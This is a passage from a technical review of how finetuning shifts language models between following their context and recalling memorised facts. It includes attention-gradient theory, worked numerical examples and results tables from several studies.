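The measurement fits at least three explanations. Falling attention may reduce context reliance, or the same training examples may lower both separately. Or most of the change in the answers may come from the value vectors or the feed-forward layers, with attention contributing little. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the attention and see how the answers change.

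### Newer models before and after finetuning

All three models date from 2023, and language model training has changed a lot since then. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared newer base models, which have only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and ranged from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

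The conflicts in this comparison are short statements of belief by a user. Du and colleagues took 3,462 facts, chose a false alternative for each, and expressed it in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements. A user might assert that London is the capital of France, cite the "World Factbook" for it, or say that their brother believes it. After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, one about whether Paris is the capital and one about London. It followed the context if it answered no to Paris and yes to London, and it followed its memory if it answered the other way round. With C and M as the numbers of such cases,

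context-following rate = C / (C + M)

Du and colleagues counted only facts that the model got right without the user's statement. They also dropped two of their 18 models because those two got fewer than 10% of the facts right without it.

Base models generally followed the false statements at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions did. The gap was particularly large for Llama3-3B, Llama3-8B and Gemma3-12B, especially when the statement expressed certainty or doubt. Qwen3-8B was a clear exception, whose instruction-tuned version agreed with the user 18.1% more than the base model. Llama3-1B gave mixed results. Its base version followed the context much more than its instruction-tuned version when statements varied in certainty, but much less when they varied in the source they cited. At most seven pairs of models remain after the exclusions, so two exceptions are a substantial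 share.

The measure also leaves out every case where the model answered yes to both questions or no to both. Suppose a base model follows the context on 30 of 100 facts, follows its memory on 20, and gives these inconsistent answers on the other 50. Its rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the instruction-tuned version follows the context on 40 facts and its memory on 60, its rate is 40%, even though it follows the context on ten more facts than the base model. A lower rate can therefore come from more consistent answers as well as from less reliance on the context.

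Du and colleagues say the rate is lower because instruction tuning encourages models to attend more strongly to instructions and demonstrations in the prompt. But the user's false statement is also in the prompt, so this explanation would more naturally predict a higher rate.

Other comparisons from 2026 are similarly uneven. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much an added sentence harms performance. On a dataset of facts, instruction tuning reduced the loss in three model families, from 25.5% to 15.3%, from 31.9% to 9.5%, and from 13.5% to 4.5%. On a second dataset, WVS, instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more consistent and Gemma-2-9B less so. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models, mainly on the capitals of countries, and found that the effect of post-training (all the training after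 pretraining) differed between families. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) finds that the gap between base and instruction-tuned models nearly vanishes when the falsehood comes in a coherent passage.

These comparisons cannot confirm or refute a rise and fall, because they test a model only before and after its training. In Goyal and colleagues' example, the endpoints are 30% and 35%, and anyone who saw only those would conclude that finetuning had slightly increased context reliance. A lower final rate could likewise follow a steady decline or a rise and a larger fall. The released versions of these newer models have usually also gone through reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, so the difference may not come from instruction finetuning at all.

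*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to the SQuAD experiment. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, mainly by on-policy distillation, in which a larger model grades each token of the smaller model's answers. To test whether the trained model used the paper it was asked about, they changed the fact that determined the answer, along with other mentions of it, and left the rest of the text alone.

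| Training | Correct on the original paper | Correct on the altered paper | Kept the old answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Larger model's reasoning, if its answer was right | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The last column covers only questions that each model answered correctly from the original paper, so the questions differ somewhat from row to row. The more a method raised accuracy on the original papers, the more it lowered accuracy on the altered ones. Training on correct answers alone, the method closest to ordinary finetuning, produced changes too small to be strong evidence. For distillation, the changes on the original and altered papers differ by 8.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1 to 12.4.

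Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the model favoured the original answer before distillation, when it hadn't seen the paper. Distillation made the model more likely to keep that answer after the paper was altered, by about 5 points where the initial preference was weakest and about 20 points where it was strongest. This fits the idea that training on documents that agree with a model's memory strengthens that memory as well as the model's reading of the documents. However, Xu and colleagues also compared only the start and end of training, so the model may have followed the altered papers more often at some point in between.

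## How two kinds of training example pull attention in turn

To explain why context reliance rises before it falls, Goyal and colleagues analysed a transformer small enough to work through by hand. In their theory, examples that need the context dominate the gradient early in finetuning and increase attention to the context. Later, examples the model could answer from memory dominate and reduce that attention.

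### A transformer with three input tokens

The model has one layer and one attention head. It reads a context, a subject and a relation, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital], and predicts the answer from the position of the last token. When the input includes a context, the correct answer is always the context token. Some inputs contain only the subject and the relation.

Let α_c, α_s and α_r be the attention weights that the last position gives to the three tokens. The output layer converts each token's value vector into a list of scores, one for every possible answer. If v(c), v(s) and v(r) are these lists, the model's scores are

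z = α_c v(c) + α_s v(s) + α_r v(r)

and a softmax turns them into probabilities. Parametric knowledge in this model is whatever v(s) contains. If the model has memorised the capital of Thailand, v(s) for "Thailand" has a high score for "Bangkok". Attention to the subject then recalls the fact, while attention to the context copies the token that stands there, true or not.

Finetuning can change the value matrix and a single combined query-key matrix, but not the output layer. All context token embeddings share one direction, and all subject token embeddings share another. A training step on one example can therefore raise attention to every context, including contexts that never occur in training.

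Goyal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of training example by what predicts the answer when finetuning begins.

| Kind of example | Input | What predicts the answer at the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-critical | context, subject, relation | Only the context, because v(s) favours no answer |
| Non-context-critical | context, subject, relation | Both, but the subject more strongly than the context |
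| Pure recall | subject, relation | The subject, if the model already knows the fact |

### The first two training steps

At the start, the head divides its weight equally between context and subject and gives none to the relation. The theory also assumes that v(c) and v(s) differ only in their score for the correct answer. The gradient formula for attention scores then reduces to

push toward the context = α_c α_s (1 − p) D

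where p is the probability of the correct answer and D is how much higher the context scores that answer than the subject does. D is positive for context-critical examples and negative for non-context-critical ones, so the two push attention in opposite directions. Pure recall examples have no context, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

In Proposition 1, Goyal and colleagues consider a mixture of the two kinds of example with context, at least half of them context-critical, and hold the value matrix fixed. They show that, for some learning rate, the first gradient step raises attention along the shared context direction and lowers it along the subject direction, and the gradient at the next step has the opposite sign in each direction.

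The upward step requires context-critical examples to pull harder at equal attention, meaning their (1 − p)D is larger in magnitude. The stated conditions don't guarantee this. Suppose there are 1,001 possible answers, the context alone gives the right one a probability of 0.01, and a memorised subject alone gives it 0.5. These numbers satisfy the definitions, but the pull toward the subject is 4.2 and the pull toward the context is at most 3.0. With equal numbers of each kind of example, attention to the context would fall from the start. The proposition therefore has to assume that the model already copies from its context fairly well, which is reasonable for a pretrained language model.

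The assumption about the mixture is less secure. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) scored the conversations in three instruction datasets and found that few depended on context. Its measure differs from Goyal and colleagues' definition, but the finding suggests that context-critical examples may often be the minority.

For the downward step, the proof lets the learning rate grow without limit. Attention to the context then approaches 1 in every example, but slightly faster in context-critical ones, so softmax saturation shrinks their gradient first. In the informal explanation, their gradient shrinks because their loss falls. The proof establishes only the direction of this second step, which can be extremely small.

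### A numerical example of the handover

A simple case has one context-critical and one non-context-critical example, each with a right and a wrong answer. Before attention weighting, the context contributes 2 to the log-odds of the right answer in both examples. The subject contributes 0 in the context-critical example and 6 in the other, where the model has memorised the fact. With weight α on the context and 1 − α on the subject, the log-odds are 2α in the context-critical example and 6 − 4α in the other.

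Let the only trainable number be x, the context's attention score minus the subject's, so that α = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the right answer in the context-critical and non-context-critical examples, a step of size η changes x by

η α(1 − α) [2(1 − p₁) − 4(1 − p₂)]

The table shows training with η = 20. The last column gives the probability of the context's answer in a knowledge conflict, where the context adds 2 for that answer and the subject adds 6 for the other.

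| Steps taken | Attention to context | Pull toward context | Pull toward subject | Context's answer in a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.072 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.911 | 0.278 | 0.347 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.902 | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.287 | 0.325 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.290 | 0.316 | 0.75 |
| Many | 0.870 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.72 |

The first step halves the pull toward the context, because the error on the context-critical example is now smaller. The pull toward the subject grows almost fivefold, because the model had relied on the subject in the non-context-critical example. As attention moves away from the subject, the error on that example rises from 0.02 to 0.09.

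Goyal and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes the last column. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, the probability of the context's answer relative to the memorised answer rises after the first step and falls after the second. The theorem doesn't give the size of the fall, which is small here.

With η = 2, attention climbs to 0.87, where the two pulls balance, and stays there. The fall in the table happens only because the first step overshoots that point. A single number that follows its gradient in small steps can't rise and then fall, because it would have to go back through values where the gradient pushes it up.

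Real finetuning takes hundreds of much smaller steps, and context reliance declines gradually over many of them, so a single overshoot is unlikely to explain the decline. Something else must change during training and move the balance point.

### When the subject learns the answer

Proposition 3 gives a possible explanation. When the value matrix can also change, one gradient step makes the subject's value more predictive of the answer in every context-critical example. After enough training, the model has memorised the answer, so the example is no longer context-critical.

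In the numerical example, let b be the amount the subject adds to the log-odds in the context-critical example. It starts at 0 and grows as the model memorises the answer. If b grows much more slowly than attention adjusts, attention stays close to the balance point for the current b, even with very small steps.

| Subject's contribution b | Attention at the balance point | Context's answer in a conflict |
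| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Attention first rises from 0.50 toward 0.87, then falls with the balance point. When b reaches 1.5, the conflict test result has returned to its starting value. At b = 2, the context-critical example no longer pulls attention toward the context.

This calculation keeps the context's contribution at 2 and the memorised subject's at 6. If all these values are learned at the same rate, the balance point instead rises slightly, to about 0.90, because the context receives most of the attention and so its value gets most of the gradient. The balance point can therefore fall this way only if memorisation grows faster than copying improves. Goyal and colleagues prove that memorisation begins, but not that it grows fast enough for this.

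Pure recall examples add to the pull toward the subject. By Proposition 2, adding one whose fact the model already knows increases the push along the subject direction at the first step. It leaves the push along the context direction unchanged because the example contains no context. The effect should be small if the relation gets almost no attention, because the subject then already has nearly all the weight. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that context reliance still fell when they removed every Alpaca example without a context.

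### How one example changes the prediction on another

The handover is a special case of a more general question: how does a training step on one example change the prediction on a different one? Ren and Sutherland derived a formula for this in 2024. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents it, a step on input x with answer y changes the log-probabilities for another input x′ by

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

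G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on the training example. For ordinary finetuning, it equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, so it shrinks as the model learns the example. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that affects the scores for x also affects those for x′. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities, which is necessary because raising one answer's probability lowers the others'.

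The formula applies directly to a single predicted token, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses it only for the first token of a response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to whole sequences by averaging the log-probability over tokens.

In the numerical example with fixed values, let x′ be the knowledge conflict. With two answers, each factor reduces to one number. At equal attention, K is 1 for the context-critical example and −2 for the non-context-critical one. The non-context-critical example therefore has twice the influence per unit of error, in the opposite direction, but its error is only 0.018, compared with 0.269 for the context-critical example. Multiplying K by the error gives 0.269 for the context-critical example and −0.036 for the other, so the combined step favours the context's answer. After the large first step, the products are 0.0145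 and −0.0181, so the next step favours the answer from memory.

The signs of K stay the same throughout that reversal, and only the balance of errors changes. Memorisation, however, can change the sign of K. As b grows, K for the context-critical example shrinks, turning negative once b exceeds 2. Training on that example then makes the model less likely to follow a conflicting context.

The formula leaves out terms of order η², so it describes the push at each point but can't predict the result of a step as large as the one in the proof. It also isn't specific to attention, because K includes every trainable parameter. The same handover could take place in the feed-forward layers while attention hardly changed.

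### Adding contexts that contradict memory

The theory suggests adding counterfactual examples, in which the context contradicts a fact the model knows and the correct answer comes from the context. An example is [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital] with the answer "Chiang Mai". Attention to the subject raises the loss on these examples, so training on them pulls attention strongly toward the context. In the numerical example, adding one counterfactual for every ten ordinary examples moves the balance point from 0.87 to about 0.99.

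Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding passages in which software had replaced the answer with another name. On Alpaca, where these equaled 10% of the original data, reliance on context improved notably for the altered biographies. On TULU, where they equaled only 1%, the improvement was minimal and the decline continued.

Neither dataset improved the model's performance on the quotations test, which requires giving a famous saying the wrong ending. If all contexts shared one direction, as the simplest reading of the theory holds, training on swapped names should also have helped with altered quotations. The model seems instead to have learned something specific to passages with swapped names.

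Accuracy on SQuAD, whose passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62% after the additions to Alpaca but didn't change significantly after the smaller addition to TULU. Goyal and colleagues explain the drop by saying that counterfactual training discourages answers that agree with the facts. More attention to the passage would not by itself cause such a loss, because the passage contains the answer. In the numerical example, moving the balance point to 0.99 lowers the probability of the right answer on an agreeing context only from 0.93 to 0.89, so the right answer is still the most likely one. The model may have learned to avoid answers it had memorized, or to imitate some other feature of the added data.

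Other data remedies have also had drawbacks. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), finetuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a context made its answers more faithful to the context but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. The scores also dropped among answers of similar length, so shorter answers don't fully explain the decline.

A more direct approach rewards the attention itself. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a small classifier to find sentences that conflict with the model's knowledge, marks them, and finetunes the model with an extra loss that falls as attention to those sentences rises. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, a test built on knowledge conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match accuracy rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. The method also filters out irrelevant sentences, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the attention loss.

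### Training only some of the attention matrices

If memorisation in the value matrix causes the fall in context reliance, freezing that matrix should reduce it. Goyal and colleagues therefore finetuned only the query and key matrices. Context reliance improved on the invented world facts but not on the biographies or the quotations, and performance on standard benchmarks could suffer.

These results don't settle whether the value matrix is responsible. Training only queries and keys also freezes the feed-forward layers, which other researchers have linked to the recall of facts, and it leaves far fewer parameters to train. The theory also doesn't predict that freezing the value matrix would eliminate the problem, since Proposition 1 already holds the values fixed.

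Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite recommendation, which is to train only the value matrix. They studied how finetuning affects in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their model uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax weights with the raw products of queries and keys:

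o = (1/N) Σ_j (k_j·q) v_j

where N is the number of positions. The task is to predict a number y from a vector x with d entries, where y = θ·x plus noise. The prompt may contain solved examples that reveal θ. Pretraining covers many random values of θ, so the model learns to infer θ from the examples and predicts zero when there are none. Finetuning then teaches it one particular task, θ₀, using prompts without examples.

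Lee and colleagues derive the error of the best solution under each training method. The table applies their formulas to vectors with five entries, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The noise variance is also the lowest possible error. The last two columns assume unlimited examples in the prompt.

| Training | θ₀, no examples | θ₀, many examples | Opposite task −θ₀, many examples |
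| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention parameters | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, also with example prompts | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Finetuning all the parameters stores θ₀ in the value matrix and removes the part of the query-key matrix that compares inputs. Every position then gets the same score, which gives the best possible prediction when the prompt has no examples. When the prompt has many examples, the head averages over unrelated inputs, and its prediction shrinks toward zero. Freezing the query-key matrix preserves the comparison but makes the prediction less accurate when the prompt has no examples.

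Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they finetuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the humanities questions of MMLU without examples in the prompt. Training all the parameters raised accuracy without examples but lowered it with seven examples. Training only the value matrix raised accuracy without examples by a similar amount and preserved accuracy with seven. Adding a loss on prompts with examples improved the humanities results further but reduced accuracy with examples on science and mathematics questions.

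The two recommendations differ mainly because they serve different aims. Lee and colleagues want the model to retain a task so that users can leave out the examples, and the value matrix is a good place to store it. Goyal and colleagues want the model to rely on its context over its memory, so storing new facts in the value matrix is a risk. The training data also differ. Lee and colleagues' finetuning prompts resemble pure recall examples, which cannot train the queries and keys to use a context. Goyal and colleagues' context-critical examples do train them to use it, so freezing them would block that part of the improvement.

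The opposite task −θ₀ is a kind of knowledge conflict, and the model with the finetuned value matrix handles it well. One reason is that linear attention weights don't have to sum to 1, so the stored task and the examples don't compete for a fixed amount of attention. The stored task also has much less influence when the prompt is long. With five entries, its average weight in the prediction falls from 5/9 without examples to 1/9 with many. The result may not carry over to ordinary knowledge conflicts, because a single false sentence in a prompt gives a language model far less evidence than an unlimited number of solved examples. Lee and colleagues also compare optimal solutions, so their analysis doesn't show whether context reliance rises and falls during training.

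### Where deep networks depart from the theory

In the one-layer model, attention to the subject means recall from memory. In a deep network, a head that attends to the subject may retrieve the context's answer instead, because earlier layers mix information between positions. Attention to the context can also trigger recall if the context mentions something the network has memorised.

With one head, any attention weight the context gains must come from the subject or the relation. A network with hundreds of heads can use some to read the context and others to recall facts, without either group losing attention. The context and the recalled facts may then compete when the model adds up the heads' outputs, and finetuning could change which has more influence by changing the size of those outputs. Feed-forward layers, which the theory leaves out, can also contribute remembered answers.

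In the theory, the context is a single token that is always the right answer, so the head only has to copy it. A real model has to find the answer in a passage and recognise that it fits the question. The theory also assumes that the embeddings of unrelated tokens overlap only in the shared directions, and that each fact occurs only once in training. Real facts overlap and recur, so an update on one can strengthen or weaken many others.

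Deep models may still have something like the theory's common direction. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder et al., 2025) identified a subspace of a finetuned model's internal vectors that controls whether the model follows its context or its prior knowledge. The same subspace worked in the base model and in instruction-tuned models of that family without this finetuning, so finetuning could shift the balance along a direction that pretraining had already created. But such a direction might not necessarily act through attention weights. Counterfactual training also failed to help with the quotations, which suggests that finetuning doesn't always move the model along this direction.

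The data-filtering experiments are still better evidence than the theory about which examples cause context reliance to fall. They support the distinction between context-critical and non-context-critical examples, but they do not show that the effect works through attention. The theory adds a mechanism that could work if memorisation outpaces copying or the training steps are large, but nobody has yet measured either condition in the models whose context reliance fell.

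## Finetuning on little-known facts and on relevant documents

A model can draw its answer from different tokens in the prompt, even when the prompt contains no context. If asked for a person's occupation, it can recall the answer from the name, or it can guess "actor" from the word "occupation" because that answer is often right. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that finetuning on little-known facts teaches a model to guess this way, even about people it knows.

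### Why little-known facts pull attention away from names

Like Goyal and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and one head. During pretraining, it learns facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). Finetuning then presents the same facts as questions, with a new token in place of the relation. The model never saw that token in pretraining, so at first it can retrieve the fact only through the subject.

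The factual salience of a fact is the score that the subject's value vector gives to the right answer:

S(s, r, a) = φ(a) · W_V φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(a) are the embeddings of the subject and the answer, and W_V is the value matrix. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, salience has a lower bound that grows with the number of times the fact appeared in pretraining. Salience doesn't depend on attention, so a model can store a fact strongly and still fail to recall it if it gives the subject too little attention weight.

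The gradient on the attention scores has the same form as in the translation model of Snell and colleagues. With weight α_s on the subject and α_r on the relation token,

push toward the subject = α_s α_r (u_s − u_r)

where u again measures how strongly a token favours the right answer over the model's current guesses. An update that moves attention to the relation token also affects other questions, because part of it raises that token's own score, which the model uses for every question with that relation. Training on one obscure actor therefore lowers attention to everybody's name when the question is about occupations.

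Suppose the only possible answers are "actor" and "painter", and the relation token adds 2 to the log-odds of "actor". The table gives the push on attention when the two tokens have equal weight.

| Training example | Name's contribution to the right answer | Relation token's contribution | Push toward the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous actor | 6 | 2 | +0.02 |
| Little-known actor | 0.5 | 2 | −0.08 |
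| Famous painter | 6 | −2 | +0.24 |
| Little-known painter | 0.5 | −2 | +0.42 |

Finetuning on little-known facts does harm when their answers are easy to guess. Low salience alone doesn't reduce attention to names. Finetuning on the little-known painter still increases attention to the name, because the relation token pushes the prediction toward the wrong answer.

A shift of attention affects some facts more than others. If a painter's name contributes 6 to the right answer, the model is right as long as the name has more than 0.25 of the weight. If another painter's name contributes only 3, it needs more than 0.40. Lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.35 would therefore make the model call the second painter an actor, but it would still identify the first correctly. In a simulation of the one-layer model, Ghosal and colleagues found that attention to the subject fell to nearly 0 as finetuning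 continued, and accuracy dropped steeply.

### How much the choice of facts matters

Ghosal and colleagues first tested this on artificial facts that all appeared in pretraining. Finetuning on the most frequent subjects gave about 10 points higher accuracy than finetuning on the least frequent, even where the model could recall every fact in its original format. The gap shrank with more pretraining, as expected if salience is the cause.

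A controlled test on real facts used questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". The questions were split by the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. One model was finetuned on the popular half and another on the unpopular half, and both were tested on questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the unpopular half. Without finetuning it was 20.1%, so even the unpopular half helped. The two finetuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as less popular ones were included.

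This is a severe test, because every training question about an occupation has the same answer, so the model never needs the name. With ordinary question sets the differences were similar or somewhat smaller, at about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. On history questions from MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 61.4% after training on the facts it knew best, 55.6% after training on those it knew least, and 58.8% after training on all of them. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the popular half, so including some well-known facts seems to offset much of the harm from obscure ones.

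The attention measurements agree with the theory. Past the first few layers, the model trained on popular facts put clearly more weight on the subject than the model trained on unpopular ones. But this compares two finetuned models, so it doesn't show whether training on unpopular facts lowered attention to the subject or training on popular facts raised it. Ghosal and colleagues also didn't increase the second model's attention to the subject to see whether its answers improved.

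### Recall can also fail without a shift in attention

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) points out that lower accuracy can have several causes. The model may have lost the fact, may still recognise it but not produce it, or may word the answer in a way the test doesn't accept. Ghosal and colleagues' theory describes the second case.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for a different cause. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies. Early in pretraining, attention to names was low, and the model learned only which birthplaces, employers and other attributes were common. Attention to names then rose before the model learned facts about individuals. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, it learned these facts without the delay. These pretraining results fit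 the idea that attention to names is needed for recall.

But when Zucchet and colleagues finetuned the model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the earlier ones within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. A small feed-forward network with no attention behaved similarly. They concluded that the new facts had mainly corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers.

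In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts of the network separately. They finetuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other facts it had known before finetuning.

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Other known facts still recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
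| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |

If shifting attention to the relation words were the main cause of the loss, training only the attention layers should have been enough to produce it. A second experiment is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about places, some with city-like names and others with random identifiers. Recall got worse as the number of facts about city-like names grew, but even a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage. Interference between similar names explains this result better than Ghosal and colleagues' theory, in which an update that raises the relation token's score hurts recall for every subject, whatever the training subject is called.

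These experiments used facts the model hadn't learned at all, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' theory concerns facts it has learned weakly. The distinction is clear in their artificial data but less so in their real data, because the least popular half of PopQA probably contains many facts that Llama-2-7B never learned. Some of the damage in the real data may therefore come from the feed-forward layers. Popularity also doesn't always predict what a model will forget. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) finetuned a model on the codes of terms used to describe genes, and a term's popularity did not predict whether the model would forget a code it had learned.

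### Relevant documents in the training prompts

In *Information Abundance Paradox* (also listed as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*), Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) changed the context of each training question but kept the question and answer the same. They hypothesized that a model is less likely to store information in its weights when the training context already supplies it.

They finetuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight "documents", of which 0, 4 or 8 were from the question's own field and the rest from another. Each document was a single sentence that a Gemini model generated with instructions to support the right answer directly. The eight together usually came to about 200 tokens, so this part of the study tests relevance and provides little evidence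 about long contexts.

The test questions came with eight supporting sentences, eight misleading ones, or none. The table shows average accuracy for the smallest and largest models.

| Model | Relevant documents in training | No documents | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Not finetuned | 23.4% | 60.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6B | 0 of 8 | 28.6% | 47.7% | 25.6% |
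| 0.6B | 4 of 8 | 26.1% | 72.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.6B | 8 of 8 | 23.2% | 73.8% | 8.9% |
| 14B | Not finetuned | 63.5% | 85.4% | 36.9% |
| 14B | 0 of 8 | 64.7% | 86.3% | 43.0% |
| 14B | 4 of 8 | 62.3% | 89.8% | 30.2% |
| 14B | 8 of 8 | 58.4% | 89.8% | 28.5% |

Increasing the number of relevant documents from zero to eight raised accuracy with supporting documents in every model and lowered it in the other two conditions. Without documents, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 6.3 points, a statistically significant drop in every model except the 8B one.

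The claim in the paper's subtitle that long-context training "undermines" parametric knowledge is strongly worded for these finetuning results. Training with eight relevant documents lowered the four smaller models' scores without context by at most 2.7 points compared with the models before finetuning. The 0.6B model mostly missed an improvement that training with irrelevant documents would have given it. Only the 14B model had a substantial loss, about 5 points. The models' increased vulnerability to misleading documents is clearer, since they scored 6 to 14 points below the original models when given such documents.

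Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that a longer context can't increase the minimum amount of task information the weights must hold to reach a given error, because a model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and do what the best model with the shorter context does. This shows that a model could store less, but not that training would cause it to store less.

### Gradients in attention and feed-forward layers

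To find out which parts of the network were learning, Uzunoglu and colleagues divided the average gradient size in the feed-forward layers by that in the attention layers. This ratio was lower when training included eight relevant documents than when it included none in all 20 combinations of model and field, and the difference was significant in 19.

The control models in this comparison trained with no documents, rather than with eight irrelevant ones, so the lower ratio could come from having any text to attend to. The same weakness applies to the attention weights, though not to the accuracy results. In Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained with relevant documents put more weight on the documents in layers 4 to 16 than a model trained without any. This measurement uses only the head with the largest total weight on the documents in each layer, so it can't show how many heads changed.

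A more direct test was to train with eight relevant documents but update only one kind of layer. With supporting documents, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models were 4.5, 9.0 and 2.2 points more accurate after training only the attention layers than after training only the feed-forward layers. With misleading documents, they were 5.9, 10.0 and 12.0 points less accurate. Without documents, they were 2 to 3 points less accurate, but the difference was significant only in the 4B model.

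This is good causal evidence that updating the attention layers makes a model rely more on its context. It doesn't show that the attention weights are responsible, because training an attention layer also changes its value vectors. The experiment also doesn't test whether the shift in gradients explains the original result, since it forces all the learning into one part of the network.

In both this study and Kaplan and colleagues', the feed-forward layers seem to have stored more of what finetuning taught. That helps when the test questions come from the same field as the training questions, but it hurts when new facts interfere with old ones. This may explain the apparent conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that attention-only training preserved recall much better than feed-forward training.

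### Instruction tuning with a passage before each response

*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), or CINGS, applies a similar idea to instruction finetuning. It places a relevant passage just before each response in the training data and computes the loss only on the response. The comparison models were trained on the same instructions and responses without the passages. Both training sets had about 29,000 examples.

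Averaged over 11 sets of questions with context, CINGS raised accuracy from 52.9% to 59.2% for Llama-2-7B, from 57.7% to 61.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.2% to 66.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were larger on NQ-Conflict, a test of knowledge conflicts, where Llama-2-7B went from 54.1% to 75.1%. Without the context, models trained with CINGS did about as well as the comparison models or worse. While answering, the CINGS models gave their largest attention weight to the context more often than the comparison models, which tended to attend to their own earlier output.

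Computing the loss on the passage as well as the response removed most of the benefit for Llama-2-7B, which then scored 55.8% on NQ-Conflict. This change also improved recall when there was no context. Training a model to predict the passage encourages it to memorise the passage, which strengthens the memorised knowledge that competes with the context.

### Why relevant context raises reliance here

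Goyal and colleagues found that models came to rely less on context even when every training example included one. They traced the drop to examples whose answers the model could largely predict without the context. If that explanation is right, relevant documents increase reliance on context in these newer studies because the models couldn't yet predict the responses on their own.

That can't be the whole explanation. Uzunoglu and colleagues used the same questions and answers with relevant and irrelevant documents, so the answers were equally predictable without context in both cases. Yet training with relevant documents increased reliance on context, measured here as the gap between accuracy with supporting documents and accuracy with misleading ones, while training with irrelevant documents reduced it. In the 0.6B model, the gap fell from 45.4 to 22.1 points after training with eight irrelevant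 documents and rose to 64.9 after training with eight relevant ones. In the 14B model, it fell from 48.5 to 43.3 with irrelevant documents and rose to 61.3 with relevant ones. The other three models show the same pattern. CINGS and its comparison models also trained on identical responses.

The important factor seems to be how much the context improves the prediction, which depends on both the context and the model's memory. The gradient formula also implies this. How well the model predicts the answer without context is a reasonable proxy for this improvement on a dataset such as SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer and the examples differ mainly in what the model already knows. The proxy fails when the passages are irrelevant.

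The differences between fields give this version some support. Before finetuning, every model had the least knowledge of law, so relevant documents could add the most there. Training with eight relevant documents also widened the gap most in law for all five models. For the 14B model, the gap grew by 18.5 points in law and by 8.7 to 12.8 points elsewhere. But law is only one of four fields, and in some of the others accuracy with supporting documents was already so high that it could hardly rise.

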